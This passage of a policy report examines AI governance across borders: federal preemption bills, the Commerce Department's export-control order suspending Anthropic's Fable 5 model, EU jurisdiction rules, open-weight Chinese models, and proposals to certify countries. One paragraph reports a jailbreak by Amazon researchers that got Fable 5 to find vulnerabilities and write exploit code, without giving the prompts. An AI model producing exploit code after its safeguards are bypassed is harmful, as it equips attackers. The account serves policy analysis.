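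The June draft would have helped by giving $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, and letting it license auditors and write conflict-of-interest rules for them. Bullock still judged that the draft would do more harm than good, mainly because of its preemption clause. He worried less about losing existing state laws than about blocking those that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that a framework suited to 2026 could stay in place long after it became inadequate.

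He would accept a one-for-one trade, in which federal audits and incident reports replace their state equivalents. The July version of the FRONTIER Act came close to that. But the Commerce Department might not enforce the federal half, since its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock answers that legal powers are worth having even if officials neglect them at first, because a later crisis may change their minds. But the states would have lost their own rules in the meantime, so his answer is more convincing for a federal floor than for a ceiling.

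The federal government is already acting without a statute. In June it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Bullock thinks case-by-case decisions like the one on Fable are a poor substitute for a law, because they give the company no settled procedure and Congress no say.

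On paper, the December bills improve on his compromise, since they would build federal capacity and leave stronger state laws in place. But they may be harder to pass. Obernolte wanted preemption from a deal with a Democrat, and a federal floor offers developers no relief from state rules. Like the highway bill, the December bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, who supports it partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Other Republicans who want their states to keep that power could also support a floor.

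## What changes when a model is used from another country?

Congress can settle disputes over AI between Ohio and California, but the United States, Italy and China have no common legislature. When people in one country use a model from another, each government has to work through whatever it can reach, such as the developer's offices, the chips, an app store or the businesses that use the model. In June 2026 the US government ordered an American developer to stop serving foreigners.

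### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending against cyberattacks. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

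Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If the order had covered only people outside the United States, the company could probably have blocked foreign internet addresses and kept serving Americans. OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when it withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks during a privacy dispute. Anthropic's shutdown was worldwide because Commerce based its order on citizenship rather than location.

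The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and objected that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

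The best argument for the order is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model underneath. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so a jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public that ability. This jailbreak apparently did much less. Anthropic later gave the same exploit task to at least eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them completed it.

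Whether that result matters depends on what the government was trying to control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches. The first restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, so Anthropic's test would count heavily against the order. The second restricts any model with a dangerous capability, even if others already have that capability. This approach is easier to administer and allows earlier action, but it would have covered the other eight models too. Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted speculation that the government was targeting the company, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply-chain risk.

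On June 26 Commerce allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for that model. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised government evaluators earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security.

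### Is a conversation with a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers US export controls on goods, software and technology. Sending a controlled item out of the country is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can also be a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule exists because an engineer can carry knowledge home without shipping anything. It does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

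If a Canadian engineer opens a file containing a model's weights at a developer's office in San Francisco, and the weights are controlled technology, the law treats this as an export to Canada. It is much harder to argue that there is an export when a Canadian student in Ohio asks the same model to explain a poem, because the student receives an answer but no weights or source code, and the model stays on the company's servers.

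In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the Fable order came, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Commerce could defend the order in at least two ways:

- **Copying through questions.** A rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Commerce could argue that access therefore gives away the technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.
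- **Dangerous answers.** Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. This is a better fit, but it would justify controlling certain answers. To justify barring foreigners from asking anything at all, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

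The legal provisions Commerce cited also fit its action poorly. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a license because its product might go to military intelligence agencies in particular countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce used them to cover every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. BIS had sent such letters before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad.

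Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal basis. He is probably right about employees who handle the weights, but the basis looks weak for ordinary users. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on the question. The government has therefore not given up its claim that it can license remote use of a model, and other developers have to plan for that. According to Mayer Brown, another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners on June 26 at the government's request, without any public order.

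### Foreigners who rent American chips

Congress was already considering whether export law should cover remote use. In January 2026, the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 to 22. The bill would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's access, over a network, to an item under US export jurisdiction if using it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The user would have to be in a different place from the item but not necessarily abroad, so a foreign student in Ohio using a server in Virginia could be covered.

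The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they aren't allowed to buy, though its wording might also reach models. Its existence weakens the government's position on Fable 5, since Congress would have little reason to grant a power Commerce already had. In late June FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, was still arguing that BIS had no authority to require a license for remote use of chips. The bill went to the Senate banking committee and will lapse in January unless the Senate passes it first. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a second bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would only let cloud providers report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily.

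In November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted rented chips without settling whether remote use is an export. Its new rule requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a data center in Malaysia buys American chips and rents them to a Chinese developer, the rule applies to the chips, which crossed a border, and the data center is responsible for knowing its customer.

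This approach is easier to defend legally than the Fable order, and it doesn't require anyone to check the nationality of millions of users. But BIS has to learn what happens inside foreign data centers, and a customer can hide behind a company registered elsewhere. The rule covers computing power but doesn't settle who may send questions to a finished model.

### European rules for foreign services

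The United States tried to control model exports, while the European Union mostly regulates services entering its market, using two laws that apply even to companies with no European office.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies under Article 3 to companies established in the EU, wherever they process data. It also applies to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, or monitor their behavior there. A foreign website with Italian text and prices in euros is probably covered, but being accessible from the EU isn't enough on its own.

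The second is the AI Act. Article 2 covers three situations that matter here:

1. A company anywhere in the world puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market.
2. A business in the EU uses an AI system.
3. A company outside the EU builds or uses an AI system whose output people use in the EU.

The third situation stops companies from avoiding the law by running their software abroad, because coverage depends much more on where people use a system's output than on where the system acts. If a Berlin landlord hires an Ohio firm to score applicants, and the firm runs the software in Ohio and emails back the scores, the law can still apply. It may also apply to the California company whose agent messaged the Berlin landlord on behalf of a renter in Columbus. That company would probably have to make sure the agent disclosed that it was an AI.

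Such a rule is harder to enforce than to write when a company has no presence in Europe. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data at once and opened an investigation.

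DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still reach the website, at least at first. DeepSeek also had no office in Italy for the Garante to inspect and no bank account there to freeze. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies have large businesses to protect in Europe, so they are more likely than DeepSeek to respond to a German regulator. Italy's competition authority did get DeepSeek to cooperate. It had investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and it closed the case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments.

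Two other privacy cases show how much a local office matters. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, partly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely. TikTok, which has a large Irish subsidiary, appealed through the courts. Several European regulators each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no European office, €20 million or more, but Clearview maintained that European law didn't apply to it. In the TikTok case, the Irish regulator treated remote access from China as a transfer of data to China, whereas US export law generally doesn't treat remote access to a model as an export.

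The AI Act has a much shorter record, since the European Commission could not fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The act requires foreign makers of these models to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the Commission someone to contact. A representative is less useful than a subsidiary with assets, and makers of open models that pose no systemic risk don't need to appoint one.

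### Copies that nobody can recall

Everything the governments did to Fable 5 and DeepSeek's chatbot depended on somebody running a service. Anthropic could switch its model off within hours because the only working copies were on servers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights can take down the download page, but a company in Toronto that already has the file can keep using it, change it and pass it on.

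DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model days before the Garante's order. An Italian company could download them and run the model on its own computers in Milan without sending any data to China. The order didn't prevent this, and there was little privacy reason to, since the main complaint was about what DeepSeek did with users' data. Hosting a foreign model at home can therefore solve one problem regulators had with the foreign service. It doesn't solve the problem of a model that helps people build weapons, because the model has the same abilities wherever it runs.

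Export law also mostly stops applying once weights are public. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on weights, which the Trump administration dropped before enforcing it, exempted weights already published. An order like the one on Fable 5 would have little effect on a published model, and the developer might not be American.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that Chinese models with downloadable weights have spread among American companies because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

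The chairs recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models as an alternative. Both measures are aimed at American users and suppliers because Congress can't order a Chinese developer to withdraw its models. A contract ban is practical because the government can ask its contractors which models they use. But DoorDash could still use the banned models, and a contractor might not know which model is inside software it bought.

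Strict controls on hosted American models could also make this harder. A Canadian company that lost Fable 5 for 18 days has a reason to keep a downloadable model as a backup, and many of the good ones are Chinese. The effect is hard to measure, but it is a drawback of an order that withdraws a service from allies without warning.

### A foreign system with wheels

Governments can more easily regulate vehicles controlled from abroad because the vehicles have to be on local roads. California can't inspect the Philippine office where some of Waymo's advisers work, but it could require the company to show that its cars in San Francisco stop safely if they lose connection to that office. The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote staff for trucks to be in the United States.

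The United States has gone further with Chinese and Russian car software. Starting with model year 2027, a Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bars the import or sale of passenger vehicles if their automated driving software, or the software that connects them to outside networks, comes from companies linked to either country. A ban on the related communications hardware starts with model year 2030. Commerce worried that a foreign government could collect data through the cars or interfere with them remotely.

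This rule, unlike the limits on remote staff, depends on who supplied the software, so it can apply to a car that never leaves Phoenix. Carmakers have to check their supply chains and declare to the Commerce Department that they comply, and customs officials can stop a vehicle at a port. The rule matters to Waymo because the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds the body of Waymo's new Ojai van. Waymo installs its own driving system in the United States and has said that the vans arrive without Zeekr's connected software.

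The car rule exempts open-source software if its human-readable source code is fully available. It isn't clear whether the exemption would cover a driving model with downloadable weights, since people can copy weights but can't read them as they read code. Commerce may have to decide whether it is enough that anyone can inspect the weights when nobody fully understands them.

An ordinary language model doesn't pass through customs or carry a registration number that officials can check. A government can still ban it from certain places, such as power plants, but then someone has to check each one. For models that could do serious harm anywhere, acting before release is much more useful, and usually only the government where the developer works can do that. Other countries then depend on that government's regulator, whether or not it is competent.

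### Certifying countries instead of companies

One proposal addresses that dependence directly. Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The organization checks whether each country's laws and regulators meet the standards. It does not license companies or approve individual models.
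3. Member countries ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains.
4. Members can also refuse to export specialized chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
5. The organization can make both trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member can't stay certified while trading freely with outsiders.

If an international organization certified countries' AI regulation, each country would keep its own inspectors, and developers wouldn't have to show their weights or trade secrets to foreign officials. If the organization had certified the United States and California's developers met American standards, Germany could admit their products without repeating every test. Germany would still need to trust the organization's judgment of American regulators.

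Aviation already works partly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but leaves decisions about restricting flights to individual countries. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of the international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but couldn't add new ones, and American airlines couldn't sell seats on Mexican flights as their own. Mexico changed its aviation law and got its rating back in September 2023.

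Mexico had a strong reason to fix the problem because its airlines wanted more American routes. An AI club would need similar pressure to get countries to join. Take a hypothetical country whose AI companies earn $10 billion a year. Meeting the club's standards would cost them $1 billion, and staying out would attract $2 billion of business from developers who want lighter rules. Staying out therefore gains the country $3 billion but loses its sales in member countries. It does better outside if members buy 20% of its AI, a loss of $2 billion, but should join if they buy 60%, a loss of $6 billion.

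Countries therefore have more reason to join the club as it grows, but the first members get little benefit from the trade ban and lose some trade themselves. The club could start with a few large markets and rely on their size, as the EU does when it regulates alone. Most countries would find it hard to ignore a group that included the United States and the EU. China has a large home market and makes some of its own chips, so staying out would hurt it less than leaving the aviation system would hurt Mexico. Without China, the restrictions would not cover many of the models that worry the House chairs.

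Open weights weaken the incentive further, because a developer that gives a model away has no sales for members to block. In principle, the import ban would also cover goods that other companies made with the model. But a customs officer can't tell whether a factory in an uncertified country designed a pump with a Chinese model, an American one or no AI at all. Members would also have to enforce the ban against their own companies, and those that saved money with uncertified models would lobby against it.

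Chip limits look like the most enforceable part of the proposal. Chips are physical, relatively few companies make the best ones, and the November rule shows that a government can hold a foreign data center responsible for its customers. Chip limits also work whether or not the finished model is free. But they work slowly, since a country keeps the chips it already has, and they give other countries a reason to build their own.

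The organization might also struggle to fail a powerful member. The FAA could downgrade Mexico without much risk, but an international body that decertified the United States would be asking other countries to stop buying from the world's leading AI developers. The United States would be an awkward case even now, because its binding frontier laws come from three states and its federal government has relied on letters to individual companies. Trager and colleagues also limit the scheme to civilian AI, so a government could avoid it by calling a project military.
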